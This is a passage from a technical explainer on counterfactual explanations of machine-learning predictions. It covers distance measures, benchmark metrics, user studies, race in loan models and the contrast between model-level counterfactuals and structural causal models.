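| 2 | 3.7, 48.0 | −1.6, 45.9 | 3.5, 33.1 | 3.7, 32.4 |
| 3 | 3.3, 28.0 | 5.3, 28.9 | 3.4, 33.4 | 3.3, 33.5 |
| 4 | 2.4, 28.5 | 4.8, 29.4 | 2.6, 35.7 | 2.4, 35.8 |
| 5 | 2.7, 18.3 | 8.4, 20.6 | 2.9, 34.1 | 2.7, 34.9 |

Clamping race made plain squared distance produce absurd GPAs, −1.6 for student 2 and 8.4 for student 5, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 4. In the table, 16.6 more exam points raise student 5's predicted score by 0.57, or about 0.034 per point. A similar calculation gives about 0.09 per point of GPA. Plain squared distance treats a point of either as the same size, so the search moves GPA roughly two and a half times as far as the exam score, even though a point of GPA is a much larger difference between students than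 an exam point.

Scaling fixes this. With scaled squares, no GPA moves by more than 0.2 once race is clamped, and with absolute differences divided by the MAD, no GPA moves at all. The explanations are then short: student 1 would have had an average predicted score with an exam score of 34.0, and student 3 with an exam score of 33.5 and a race of "white". Clamping is still needed, because even with this distance the unclamped search gave four of the five students a fractional race. It takes much more computation when there are many discrete features, since ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations of values to try.

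The printed formula for the scaled squares divides each squared change by the feature's standard deviation, but it should divide by the variance, which is the standard deviation squared. As printed, the formula gives a distance that still depends on the units. If the exam scores were in tenths of a point, each squared change would be a hundred times as large but the standard deviation only ten times as large, so the exam would count ten times as much in the distance. The results suggest that the error is only in the printed formula. Based on the slopes above and the spread of these five students' marks, dividing by the standard deviation would have moved student 5's GPA by well over a point, but it moved by 0.2.

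### The diabetes experiment

The second experiment used data on women of Pima heritage, with eight features that include age, body mass index and number of pregnancies. A similar network returned a diabetes risk between 0 and 1. The search that aimed for 0.5 and ended at 0.51 came from this experiment. This time Wachter and colleagues used only the MAD-weighted distance, and they limited each feature to its range in the training data.

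The explanations again changed very little. One woman would have had that score if her insulin level in a two-hour blood test had been 154.3, and another if hers had been 169.5. A third would have needed a glucose concentration of 158.3 and an insulin level of 160.5. The authors compare these statements to how doctors already describe risk factors, except that the statements also take a patient's other measurements into account.

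Capping keeps each value within its range but doesn't prevent implausible combinations. An age of 21 and a history of ten pregnancies may each occur in the data, but they are very unlikely to occur in the same woman. The third explanation changes glucose and insulin together. The body releases insulin in response to glucose, but the distance doesn't account for this link, so a doctor would have to judge whether the two readings make sense together.

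### Adversarial examples

With images, the nearest counterfactual is often an adversarial example, a picture altered by one of the adversarial perturbations described earlier. A linear score shows how this can happen. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has 150,528 inputs. Suppose each input runs from 0 to 1 and the model's weights have an average size of 0.01. If every input changes by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, in whichever direction raises the score, nobody would notice, but the score rises by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the score is the logarithm of the odds, as it often is, the odds of the new label become more than 300 times what they were.

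The Euclidean length of this change is only about 1.5. Changing a single colour value from 0 to 1 has a length of 1 and raises the score by 0.01. A search that minimises Euclidean distance will therefore choose the invisible change over any change a person would notice.

Wachter and colleagues note that most methods for finding adversarial examples favour small changes to many inputs, while a useful explanation changes only a few. But choosing a distance that favours sparse changes does not fully prevent adversarial examples, because researchers have also fooled image classifiers by altering a single pixel. The paper's informal explanation is that the altered images lie slightly outside the space of real images. Wachter and colleagues conclude that it is at least as important for a counterfactual to come from a "possible world" as to be close to the original input, and that counterfactuals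 will not be reliable explanations for images until researchers can describe what real images have in common.

The problem also arises with data other than images. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) identified conditions under which popular methods for generating counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are equivalent. They also derived upper limits on how far apart the methods' solutions can be, and checked these limits on several real datasets.

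Even if the procedures are the same, one result seems to explain a decision while the other seems to expose a defect. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, attribute this difference to the meaning of what changes. A loan applicant knows what income is, but the red value of one pixel means nothing to people. Browne and Swift conclude that good explanations of deep networks will require ways to interpret what the hidden layers represent.

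In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben (2020) distinguishes the two differently, by the true label and the tolerance for distance. An adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual may be classified correctly and can also be further from the original input. On this view, determining whether a given x′ is an adversarial example requires knowing its correct label as well as the model and the distance.

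### Four checks and what they trade off

Researchers usually judge counterfactuals by several measures at once. Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026) define the main ones in *RecourseBench*, a comparison of 27 methods:

- Validity is the share of people for whom the method finds an input that gets the desired class.
- Proximity is the average Euclidean distance between x and x′.
- Sparsity is the average number of features that differ between x and x′.
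- Plausibility is the average distance from x′ to its nearest neighbours in the training data, in this case the nearest five.

Lower numbers are better for every measure except validity. Other papers use the same terms for different formulas, so numbers from different papers are rarely comparable. *FlowCF* (2026), for example, calculates sparsity as a fraction of all features, with separate figures for numerical and categorical ones, and bases proximity on absolute differences.

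They are easier to compare within one benchmark. The table compares the 2017 method with two later ones, CoGS and CFVAE, on a linear model that predicts loan default from 20 features. CFVAE generates counterfactuals with a network trained to imitate the data. Each result is an average over a sample of up to 50 people with unfavourable predictions.

| Method | Validity | Features changed | Distance from x | Distance from real cases |
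|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 method | 100% | 7.7 | 0.128 | 0.170 |
| CoGS | 100% | 1.0 | 0.331 | 0.335 |
| CFVAE | 100% | 12.8 | 2.137 | 0.026 |

Each of these methods did best in one column and worse in the others. The 2017 method found the closest counterfactuals but changed nearly eight features. CoGS changed one feature but had to change it a lot. CFVAE stayed very near real cases, but those cases were almost 17 times as far from the applicant as the nearest counterfactual.

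With a neural network, the 2017 method's validity fell to 70% on the same data and to 74% on a dataset about reoffending. The benchmark's averages for the other measures include only the successes, so failing on the hardest cases can improve a method's average distance and sparsity. On the reoffending data, the 2017 method's average distance fell from 0.162 with the linear model to 0.070 with the network, and some of that improvement may come from leaving out the 26% of people for whom it found no counterfactual.

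The plausibility measure also has a weakness, because an input that has barely moved from a real person's data is still close to it and so scores well. An adversarial image would pass easily because it is very close to a real photograph. In *CEL*, a benchmark of 14 methods and 18 datasets, Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) use a stricter test. They train a model to estimate the density of the data around each point, separately for each predicted class, and measure how likely x′ is among the cases with the desired prediction.

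By that test, no method was best at everything. The 2017 method and a similar one produced close counterfactuals that may fall in regions with little data. The two methods that most reliably combined validity and plausibility depend on models of the data. When the task was to predict a number instead of a class, Furman and colleagues found the 2017 method best on every measure, but they compared it with only one other method. *PAR* (2026), which tests another method on credit and income data, likewise reports that greater plausibility often reduces proximity.

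How much farther away a plausible counterfactual is than the nearest one depends on the data. In *P2CE*, de Oliveira, Valdrighi and Raimundo (2026) measured this by comparing a search for the nearest counterfactual with a search that also rejects outliers. They identified outliers with an isolation forest, a set of decision trees that split the data repeatedly, in which a point that ends up alone after only a few splits counts as unusual. Using a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, they tested 50 people from each of three datasets. In German credit data, none of the nearest counterfactuals was an outlier, so rejecting outliers added no distance. In American census data on income, 16% were outliers. Rejecting outliers during the search reduced this to 2% and increased the average distance by 24%, from 0.138 to 0.171. The final check used a detector closely related to the one that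 guided the search, which probably made the result look better than it was.

One person in the census data worked 30 hours a week, and a neural network gave them a 32% chance of having a high income. Two of DiCE's four suggestions included a 97-hour working week, and the detector classed all four as outliers. The new method's three suggestions all passed. They were a 52-hour week, a degree, and a 36-hour week with $7,520 in capital gains, and each also required getting married. Married people who work 52 hours a week are common in the data, so the first suggestion describes a possible person, but it is still odd advice, which the detector can't identify.

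Stefanowski (2026) concludes in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* that there are no clear guidelines for choosing among the measures, beyond checking validity. Many of the measures conflict, and even very similar methods can return quite different counterfactuals. One proposed remedy is to run several methods and discard any counterfactual that another one beats on some measure and at least matches on the rest. From those that remain, the user takes the one closest to a hypothetical ideal that has the best value on every measure. This avoids asking people for their preferences, but measuring closeness to the ideal again requires a common scale, this time for measures instead of features. Someone still has to decide how many extra feature changes are worth a given gain in plausibility.

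### How the measures compare with people's judgements

All these measures are meant to indicate how good an explanation is. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do. They trained classifiers to predict whether a mushroom is poisonous, which of seven weight categories a person is in, and whether a patient has heart disease. They then generated counterfactuals with a method that steers towards typical members of the target class. The method succeeded for 755 of 1,625 mushrooms, 211 of 423 people in the weight data and 25 of 60 heart patients.

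The team scored these counterfactuals on seven automated measures and selected 85 that reflected the variety of scores. Three of the measures were sparsity, proximity and closeness to the training data. The other four were:

- diversity, or how unrelated the changed features are to each other;
- the oracle score, which multiplies the probabilities that two separately trained classifiers give to the new class;
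- the trust score, which compares the distance to real cases of the new class with the distance to cases of any other class;
- completeness, or how much of the importance of the top five features belongs to features that changed.

They recruited 167 people online, and each rated 12 counterfactuals. This produced 2,004 sets of ratings, or about 24 per counterfactual. Participants judged whether the prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The five answers tended to rise and fall together, so the team averaged them into a single score.

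Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score had a statistically significant correlation with this combined rating, and it was a modest 0.31. The correlations for the other six measures were all between −0.1 and 0.1. The results differed between datasets. For mushrooms, several measures, including sparsity and proximity, correlated negatively (−0.38 to −0.64) with satisfaction, sufficiency of detail and the combined rating. For the weight data, diversity, trust and completeness correlated positively (0.37 to 0.52) with several ratings. For heart disease, no correlations were significant.

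Liedeker and colleagues take the mushroom result to mean that people preferred fewer and smaller changes. That may be right, but on their questionnaire 1 meant "definitely yes" and 4 meant "definitely no", and they do not mention reversing the numbers. If they did not reverse them, a negative correlation means that people preferred more and larger changes. The correlations are equally strong either way.

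Combining the measures did not help much. The team tried all 127 possible combinations with five kinds of statistical model and tested each on counterfactuals it had not seen. On average, every kind of model they report predicted the ratings worse than guessing the mean rating each time. They present one example in detail, satisfaction with the heart disease explanations. The best combination for that example used three measures and accounted for 33% of the variation, and adding more measures made the predictions worse.

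This is good evidence against treating any of the seven measures as a general substitute for asking people, but weaker evidence that they are irrelevant. With 25 or 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more, and models with up to seven inputs easily overfit so few cases. Individual raters also agreed little with one another, which limits how well anything could predict their ratings. All the counterfactuals were valid and came from one method that already aims for plausibility, so participants never saw the worst failures, such as a GPA of 8.4. Participants also judged other people's cases, and someone whose own loan is at stake might care much more about the size of a change.

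### Which demands can be met together

Some demands on an explanation method logically conflict, so no method can meet them all. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) list nine properties that one might want from a method, identify seven combinations that no method can satisfy for every classifier and every input, and prove that every combination their results do not rule out is achievable.

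Three of the properties describe the familiar kind of counterfactual explanation. Success means the method always returns at least one explanation. Novelty means an explanation contains only values the person does not already have. Weak validity means that putting those values into the person's data, without changing the rest, changes the decision. A single method can have all three properties, and Amgoud and Cooper show that every method that minimises a distance belongs to the family defined by novelty and weak validity.

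They also prove that a method has all three properties exactly when it ranks the possible changes in some order that puts those with novelty and weak validity above all others, and returns the top of the ranking. The axioms allow any such order, so the ranking can use either the MAD-weighted distance or plain squared distance. Closeness and plausibility are not among the nine properties, so the trade-off between them remains a practical matter.

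Strong validity is more demanding, because it requires the new values to change the decision for anyone who has them, whatever the rest of their data. The loan explanation fails this test. Savings of £8,000 would have been enough for the applicant who earns £30,000, but the lender would refuse someone with the same savings and an income of £20,000, who would score only 0.6.

No method can combine success, novelty and strong validity. Suppose a lender approves people with either a mortgage or a car loan, but refuses people with both or neither. An applicant with neither would have been approved with a mortgage, but a mortgage does not guarantee approval, because people who also have a car loan are refused. The same is true of a car loan, and having both leads to refusal. The method must either give an explanation that depends on the rest of the applicant's data or give none.

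The same lender shows why a method cannot always give everyone with the same decision the same explanation, if the explanation must also contain something new to each of them. The lender refused the applicant with both loans and the applicant with neither. Any explanation that mentions having or not having a mortgage describes something already true of one of them, and so does any explanation that mentions a car loan.

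Another kind of explanation identifies the part of a person's existing data that the decision depended on. Amgoud and Cooper call this a necessary reason, and in its strict form, replacing it with any other value must change the decision. They argue that people would prefer necessary reasons because such reasons are short and cover many alternatives at once, but they did not test this on people. Often no necessary reason exists. The loan applicant has none, because an income of £30,000 would count only if every other income led to approval, and £31,000 would not lead to approval.

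## Reading the result as a statement about the prediction

Whichever distance the search uses, its result shows only that the model would have returned y′, or a score within the tolerance of y′, if it had received x′ instead of x. Anyone with access to the model can check this by entering x′ and looking at the score.

This is a causal statement, because the computer produces the score from the inputs. Changing an input and watching the score is an unusually clean experiment, since the experimenter can change income alone, hold every other input fixed and repeat the run at will. But the experiment changes the model's input, not the person's actual income. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) uses one set of symbols for the true features of a person or object and another for the values plugged into the algorithm. The plugged-in values cause the output regardless of the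 causal relations among the true features.

The usual wording of an explanation blurs this distinction. The search changed only the number in the income field, but "If your income had been £45,000" sounds like a statement about the applicant's actual earnings. Earning £45,000 would have had the same effect on the prediction as changing that number only if the lender had recorded the higher income correctly and every other field had stayed the same.

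The result also covers only one point in the input space. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. Her bank refuses her a loan and suggests raising the balance to $14,000. She expects that an income of $55,000 would let her save $5,000 a year, so she plans to reapply at 34. Her plan assumes that the model would accept the higher balance together with a higher income and a greater age, and that it would also accept a balance above $14,000. The explanation guarantees neither. Some models, such as random forests, which combine many decision trees, can have an irregular decision boundary, where going further in the recommended direction leads back to a refusal.

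Günther and colleagues turn her assumptions into conditions that a bank could check. A region of accepted inputs is monotone in a feature if raising that feature by any amount, from any point in the region, never takes the score below the threshold. A counterfactual input is stable if the model accepts every input in some box around it, where a box sets a lower and an upper limit for each feature.

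When the features are continuous, the exact nearest counterfactual is never stable in this sense. If the model accepted every point in such a box, it would also accept a point slightly closer to x than x′, so x′ would not be the nearest. In the loan example, an income of £45,000 with savings of £2,000 scores exactly 0.8, and the model refuses the loan if either amount falls by £1.

### Why the 2017 method uses no causal model

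Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the variables as if they were independent. They give several reasons for not using a causal model, some of which support more than others.

One reason for this reading, from the theory of knowledge, is that a statement about a belief can be true whatever the world is like. Similarly, a counterfactual statement about a classifier is true if f(x′) = y′. But the paper also describes counterfactuals as showing a dependency on "the external facts that led to that decision", and an applicant's actual income is an external fact. The model depends on that income only through the applicant's record. The argument from belief does not establish how a change in income would alter the record, including its other fields, because that depends on the world.

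The second reason is that people can use an explanation to look for mistakes in their files. Wachter and colleagues read European data protection law as giving people the right to correct inaccurate data, but not requiring the organisation to reveal which records influenced the decision most. Someone with a large file could have to check tens of thousands of items. If the explanation mentions only income, they can start there. Using an explanation this way requires no causal model, because correcting an entry changes one input and leaves the rest alone, however closely the features are linked in the real world.

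If errors are independent and follow Laplace distributions with typical sizes proportional to the MADs, the probability of the record falls exponentially with its MAD-weighted distance from the true values, so the nearest counterfactual is also the most likely mistake. In the loan example, a true income of £45,000 is 1.5 MADs from the record, and true savings of £8,000 are 3 MADs from it. If typical errors are as large as the MADs, the record is about 4.5 (e^1.5) times as probable under the income error as under the savings error. If typical errors are a tenth of that size, the ratio is more than three million (e^15). Either way, the applicant should check the income first.

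Under the Laplace distribution, if b is the typical size of an error, one error of size 2b is as probable as two errors of size b in two similar features. Under a normal distribution with standard deviation b, the two smaller errors would be e (about 2.7) times as probable as the single large one, so the most likely explanation would be a small mistake in nearly every field. The Laplace distribution suits clerical errors better, because a clerk who mistypes an income is more likely to get one field badly wrong than to get nearly every field slightly wrong.

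The calculation ranks possible mistakes but doesn't show that anyone made one. If errors in income are typically about £1,000, an error of £15,000 or more has a probability of about 3 in 10 million, so the record is almost certainly right and the refusal has nothing to do with a mistake. The calculation also ignores how common different incomes are among applicants. Errors are not independent when a lender merges the files of two people with the same name, because many fields are then wrong at once. In that case, checking income first is no better than checking any other field first.

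A third reason is that causal models are hard to build and to explain. For the diabetes data, someone would have to work out how age, body mass index and number of pregnancies affect one another, and then explain it to patients. Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, holds that advice about actions needs a causal model, but agrees that complete ones are notoriously hard to obtain. This difficulty is a good reason not to promise anything that requires a causal model, but it doesn't justify assuming that the features are independent. Several methods for advising people make that assumption, which Beckers points out rarely holds.

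Wachter and colleagues wanted to show how much counterfactual explanations can do with minimal assumptions, and they can do enough to help people understand or contest a decision. They acknowledge that counterfactuals from an accurate causal model may be useful to experts, such as doctors deciding which treatment would move a patient out of an at-risk group. This is a large exception, since doctors seldom want to lower a risk score for its own sake.

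### A marker that the disease produces

Suppose a disease raises the level of a marker in the blood. The marker has a mean of 0 in healthy people and 2 in sick people, and in both groups it follows a normal distribution with a variance of 1. Half of the people tested have the disease. By Bayes' rule, the odds of disease at a marker level of x are the ratio of the two densities:

exp(−(x − 2)² / 2) / exp(−x² / 2) = exp(2x − 2)

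The log-odds are therefore 2x − 2. A model trained on enough of these people will learn this formula, and no model that uses only this marker could do better. At every marker level, the probability the trained model returns is the share of untreated people at that level who have the disease.

For a patient with a marker of 2, the log-odds are 2, so the model returns 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or 0.88. A target score of 0.5 requires log-odds of 0, so the counterfactual input is a marker of 1. The choice of distance does not matter because the marker is the only feature and only one value of it gives 0.5. The explanation is that the model would have returned 0.5 if the marker had been 1, and this is true.

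A doctor gives the patient a drug that lowers the marker to 1 and has no other effect. The disease produces the marker, and lowering the marker doesn't affect the disease. The model now returns 0.5, but the probability that the patient has the disease is still 0.88. If 100 patients with a marker of 2 took the drug, a doctor who relied on the model would expect 50 of them to have the disease, but about 88 would.

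Suppose instead that the patient never took the drug, and a technician typed 2 when the laboratory had measured 1. Correcting the entry changes the same input by the same amount, but now 0.5 is the right probability. The patient's body produced a marker of 1 without treatment, as in the people on whom the model was trained, and half of those with that reading are sick. In the drug case, the patient's body had already produced a 2, and that reading still counts as evidence. The model gives the same probability in both cases because it receives only the number.

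*Causal Machine Learning* illustrates the general point with a farmer's sprinkler, which runs for longer at some times of year than at others. The farmer can infer something about the season from finding that the sprinkler has run for ten minutes, but not from switching it on for ten minutes. A classifier learns from observed values, so its probabilities may no longer apply once somebody sets the values on purpose.

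### How the prediction and the mechanism come apart

The marker is an effect of the outcome, and such features are common in everyday data as well as in medicine. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) studies a classifier that judges from a photograph whether a person is young. In its causal model, making the person older makes grey hair and glasses more likely and brings other signs such as wrinkles, but these features do not affect age. The classifier might have answered "young" if the hair had been brown, but dyeing the hair would not make the person younger.

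A feature and an outcome can also be correlated because they share a cause. In Beckers's example, a bank grants a loan when income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000, and people with savings above a million take out a safety-deposit box. Everyone with a box therefore gets a loan, and a model trained on the bank's decisions might learn to predict approval for anyone who has one. "If you had had a safety-deposit box, the model would have predicted approval" would be a correct counterfactual explanation. But an applicant with an income of 50,000 and savings of 15,000 who took out a box would have a total of 125,000, and the bank would still refuse.

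*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) discusses a similar case with real medical images, in which DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks to detect a viral infection from chest X-rays. The networks relied partly on laterality markers, the labels that show which side of the body is which. Swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. The swap correctly showed that the networks depended on the markers, but the markers predicted infection only because the positive and negative images came from different sources. On images from new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.

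Omitted causes are harder to notice because the search varies only the model's inputs, so a cause nobody recorded cannot appear in any explanation. If illness leads to many defaults but the lender does not ask about health, illness will not appear. An omitted cause can also make a recorded feature look more important than it is. Suppose people with insecure jobs save less and default more, and the lender records savings but not job security. The model will then give savings extra weight as a sign of a secure job. A gift of £6,000 would raise the applicant's score to 0.8 without making their job more secure.

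Finally, the explanation changes one feature and holds the others constant, but in real life features can change together. *Causal Machine Learning* describes a person who is refused a loan by a model and advised to increase their income. They change jobs to earn more, which resets their years of employment to zero, and the model rejects them again.

The mistake can go in the other direction too. In Beckers's example, savings equal an initial deposit plus three-tenths of income, and the bank adds income to five times savings. An applicant with an income of 60,000 and a deposit of 10,000 has savings of 28,000 and a total of 200,000, which is 25,000 too low. If savings stayed constant, the applicant would need an income above 85,000. But an extra 10,000 of income would also add 3,000 to savings, raising the total by 25,000, so any income above 70,000 would be enough.

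### Why a more accurate model does not help

These failures can occur even when a model predicts well. Martens and Provost held that explaining a model helps to explain the world when the model reflects reality. "Reflects reality" can mean that the model predicts correctly or that it works in the same way as the thing it predicts. The disease model predicts as accurately as its one input allows, but its counterfactual is still no guide to what lowering the marker would do.

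Oh and Jin generalize this point. Accuracy tests compare a model's predictions with outcomes, and faithfulness tests compare an explanation with the model. Neither compares how the model reaches its answers with how the world produces the outcome, so better results on both would not show whether these processes match.

More test data also cannot show which of two features a model uses if the features always occur together. Suppose infected patients lie differently on the X-ray table from healthy patients in every hospital that researchers can reach. A model that uses posture and a model that uses the lungs would then give the same predictions on every image researchers could collect, so their accuracy would be identical. An image of an infected patient lying as healthy patients do would distinguish the models, but researchers would have to arrange that case or edit an image to create it.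 To do that, they must already know which part of the picture shows the disease and which shows the posture.

In Oh and Jin's most extreme case, two models agree with the phenomenon on every possible input, but only one has the same internal structure as the phenomenon. A scientist who happened to have that model and believed its explanation would be right by luck. Counterfactual explanations could not show that the two models differ, because they depend only on the models' scores, which are identical.

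Oh and Jin still accept that explanations can suggest hypotheses, which researchers must then check against independent theory or by experiment. Martens and Provost, for example, needed knowledge about websites, not about the classifier, to make sense of the word "welcome".

Other researchers make the same distinction for other kinds of explanation. *Learning from learning machines* (2021) concludes that methods for highlighting the most influential pixels in a decision explain how the model works, not the world that generated the data. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) examines how a prediction changes when one switches a feature on or off and keeps the others constant. The change does not generally reveal a real-world cause, but the paper identifies conditions under which it does.

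Causal graph theory gives one simple case in which changing an input changes the prediction by as much as changing the real feature would change the probability of the outcome, with the other features held fixed. In this case, the inputs include every direct cause of the outcome and none of its effects, anything else that affects the outcome is independent chance, and the model has learned the true probabilities. The disease model does not fit this case because its only input is an effect of the outcome. Nobody can tell from a model alone whether its inputs meet these requirements.

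### What a change of race shows

As a statement about the prediction, a counterfactual can also show that the score depends on race or another protected attribute. Suppose the nearest counterfactual input changes a person's recorded race, and the distance counts this change like any other. Then the score depends on race. If it did not, restoring the original race would reduce the distance without changing the score, so the input would not have been the nearest.

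Wachter and colleagues draw this conclusion from their law-school results, where the explanations for the black students included a change of race. A search can stop before it reaches the nearest input, so a careful auditor would restore the original race and rerun the model to see whether the score changes.

The counterfactual shows only that the network would have returned a different score for the same marks with a 0 in the race field. It does not establish how the student would have done at law school if they had been white, which would depend on everything that race affects in a person's life. Wachter and colleagues also note that dependence on race does not by itself prove illegal discrimination, because there may be a legal justification for using the attribute.

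A counterfactual explanation that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant to the prediction. In the law-school results, the network's predictions depended on race for every student, yet none of the explanations for white students included a change in race.

The same can happen to people whom a model disadvantages. Suppose the lender's model subtracts 0.1 from the score of every black applicant. A black applicant with an income of £30,000 and savings of £2,000 then scores 0.4 instead of 0.5. The MADs are still 10 for income and 2 for savings, and a change of race counts as a distance of 1. Raising income to £50,000 reaches the threshold at a distance of 2, while changing race and raising income to £45,000 reaches it at a distance of 2.5. The nearest counterfactual is therefore an income of £50,000, and the explanation does not mention race, although a white applicant with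 the same savings would need an income of only £45,000. The lender chooses how much distance a change of race adds, and race would appear in the explanation only if that distance were less than 0.5.

A more direct test is to change the applicant's race and see whether the decision changes. Wachter and colleagues contrast their method with that of Kusner and colleagues, who count a decision as fair only if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different race or sex. Even this test can miss the effect of race in a single case. Changing only the race field for the applicant above raises the score from 0.4 to 0.5, and the lender still refuses. For a black applicant with the same savings and an income of £48,000, the same change raises the score from 0.76 to 0.86, which is enough to turn a refusal into an approval.

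If the lender removes race from the inputs, no explanation can mention it, but the model may still treat black applicants worse through features such as their address. Wachter and colleagues cite a study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which algorithms became less accurate and slightly more racist when they used mainly features that people believed to be fair. Wachter and colleagues conclude that large-scale statistical analysis is likely to be better than explanations of individual decisions at uncovering systematic bias.

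### Whether an explanation needs more than this

Some philosophers object that counterfactuals of this kind explain too little. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (2021) draws on the philosophy of science to argue that a satisfactory explanation must also contain one or more causal equations that support the counterfactuals. In *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, Baron (2023) discusses a related objection from a systematic review by Chou and colleagues that the counterfactual approach does not clearly provide causal understanding.

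The strength of the objection depends on what one wants to explain. If one wants to explain the decision, the model itself, score = f(x), is already a causal equation. It produces every score the lender uses and makes the counterfactual true, even though the applicant has not seen it.

That is still a limitation. Beckers builds on the work of the philosopher James Woodward, who holds that an explanation should let us see what difference various changes would have made. An applicant who learns that an income of £45,000 would have been enough does not learn that £40,000 with savings of £4,000 would also have been enough. With the lender's formula, the applicant could work out the result of any such change. When the formula is that short, disclosing it would be the better explanation. Few applicants could use the formula for a network of millions of weights, so in that case several counterfactuals,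 each given with the limits within which it holds, are a reasonable substitute.

The objection succeeds if the goal is to explain the outcome, such as why applicants like this one default, because no number of counterfactuals about the lender's model will produce an equation for repayment. In *From What Ifs to Insights*, Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025) compare explainable AI with causal inference, the field that estimates what causes what from data. They find that both fields share the core idea of asking what would have happened under different circumstances, but use and interpret it differently. For example, running the model once shows whether it would have approved the loan if this applicant's income had been £45,000. Working out whether the applicant would have repaid the loan at that income requires evidence about what makes people repay.

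## Asking about the true outcome instead of the prediction

Answering a question about the true outcome requires a description of how the world produces it, such as a structural causal model. This model has one equation for each variable, which computes that variable from its direct causes and a background variable. The background variable has no causes within the model and stands for everything else that affects the result.

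The blood marker from the previous section needs one main equation:

marker = 2 × disease + noise

Disease is 1 for a sick person and 0 for a healthy one. It has no causes in this small model, so its equation copies a background variable that is 1 or 0. The noise in the marker's equation has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which reproduces the earlier population. The marker's equation has a direction, because the right-hand side produces the left. One could rearrange it to compute the disease from the marker, but that would wrongly describe the marker as a cause of the disease.

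### What the marker would have been without the disease

Suppose a patient is ill and has a marker of 2. What would the marker have been without the disease? The standard method for answering this comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and has three steps: abduction, action and prediction. Abduction uses what actually happened to work out the background, which here is the noise. Since 2 = 2 × 1 + noise, this patient's noise is 0. Action replaces the equation for the disease with "disease = 0". Prediction then recomputes the marker as 2 × 0 + 0 = 0, so without the disease this patient's marker would have been 0.

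The counterfactual explanation of the classifier's score gave a marker of 1, the level at which sick and healthy people are equally common. That level depends on the population, so the explanation gives the same value for every patient whose score has to come down to 0.5. The answer about the disease is also correct, but it starts from the patient's own marker and subtracts the 2 points that the disease added. An ill patient with a marker of 3 has noise of 1 and would have had a marker of 1 without the disease. An ill patient with a marker of 0.5 would have had a marker of −1.5. The classifier gives this second patient a probability of only 0.27, so there is no high score to explain.

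Changing the target score would not fix this. With a target of 0.12, the search returns a marker of 0, which is right by coincidence for the patient with a marker of 2 and wrong for the patient with a marker of 3.

If nobody knows whether the patient with a marker of 2 is ill, abduction leaves two possibilities. With probability 0.88 the patient is ill and the noise is 0, and with probability 0.12 the patient is healthy and the noise is 2. Without the disease, the marker would therefore have been 0 with probability 0.88 and 2 with probability 0.12. The classifier's score is useful here only together with the equation for the marker.

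### Changing an equation or changing the background

The action step above is an intervention. It sets a variable from outside, cutting it off from its usual causes, and leaves the background variables unchanged. The result is an interventional counterfactual. A backtracking counterfactual instead keeps every equation and changes the background variables, preferably as little as possible, until the equations produce the required value.

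The choice comes from an old problem about deterministic worlds. If an event had turned out differently, either the laws or the starting conditions must have been different. Lewis, whose possible worlds appeared earlier, chose the laws and imagined a "small miracle" that breaks them locally. Pearl's interventions are a precise version of the same choice. The first general formal account of the alternative came from von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*. Their example has three variables, with background variables a, b and c:

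X = a, Y = X + b, Z = X + Y + c

Someone observes X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, so a = 1, b = 1 and c = −1. The table shows what would follow from each of two suppositions.

| Supposition | Method | What changes | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X had been 2 | Intervention | equation for X | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| X had been 2 | Backtracking | a = 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Y had been 3 | Intervention | equation for Y | 1 | 3 | 3 |
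| Y had been 3 | Backtracking | b = 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Y had been 3 | Backtracking | a = 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Y had been 3 | Backtracking | a = 1.5, b = 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 3.5 |

Intervention and backtracking agree about a change in X because X has no causes in the model besides a, and the same equations determine everything downstream either way. Y depends on both X and b, so a different Y could have come from a change in either or both. Backtracking from a different Y may therefore change X, while an intervention on Y never does.

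Backtracking also needs a rule for choosing among its solutions. If the rule is to minimise the sum of squared changes, the shared change is best, with a sum of 0.5 compared with 1 for each of the others. If a squared change in a counts nine times as much as one in b, the best solution has X at 1.1 and Z at 3.1, which is close to the interventional answer. Making the causes of Y harder to change brings the backtracking answer closer to the interventional one.

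One of the backtracking solutions for Y in the table matches the interventional one. *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations* (Fatemi, Sharifian and Yassaee, 2025) proves that such a solution always exists when the equations are invertible, meaning that the observed values determine every background variable. Each variable then has its own background variable, which can be adjusted to account for the change.

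Without such a variable, the two methods can contradict each other. In a well-known example of Pearl's, a court orders an execution, a captain gives the signal, two riflemen shoot and the prisoner dies. If the first rifleman had not shot, an intervention implies that the prisoner still dies, because the second rifleman still shoots. Backtracking keeps the model's rule that the riflemen always obey, so the court cannot have ordered the execution, and the prisoner lives. Backtracking has no answer for the case where only the second rifleman shoots, because no decision by the court leads to that.

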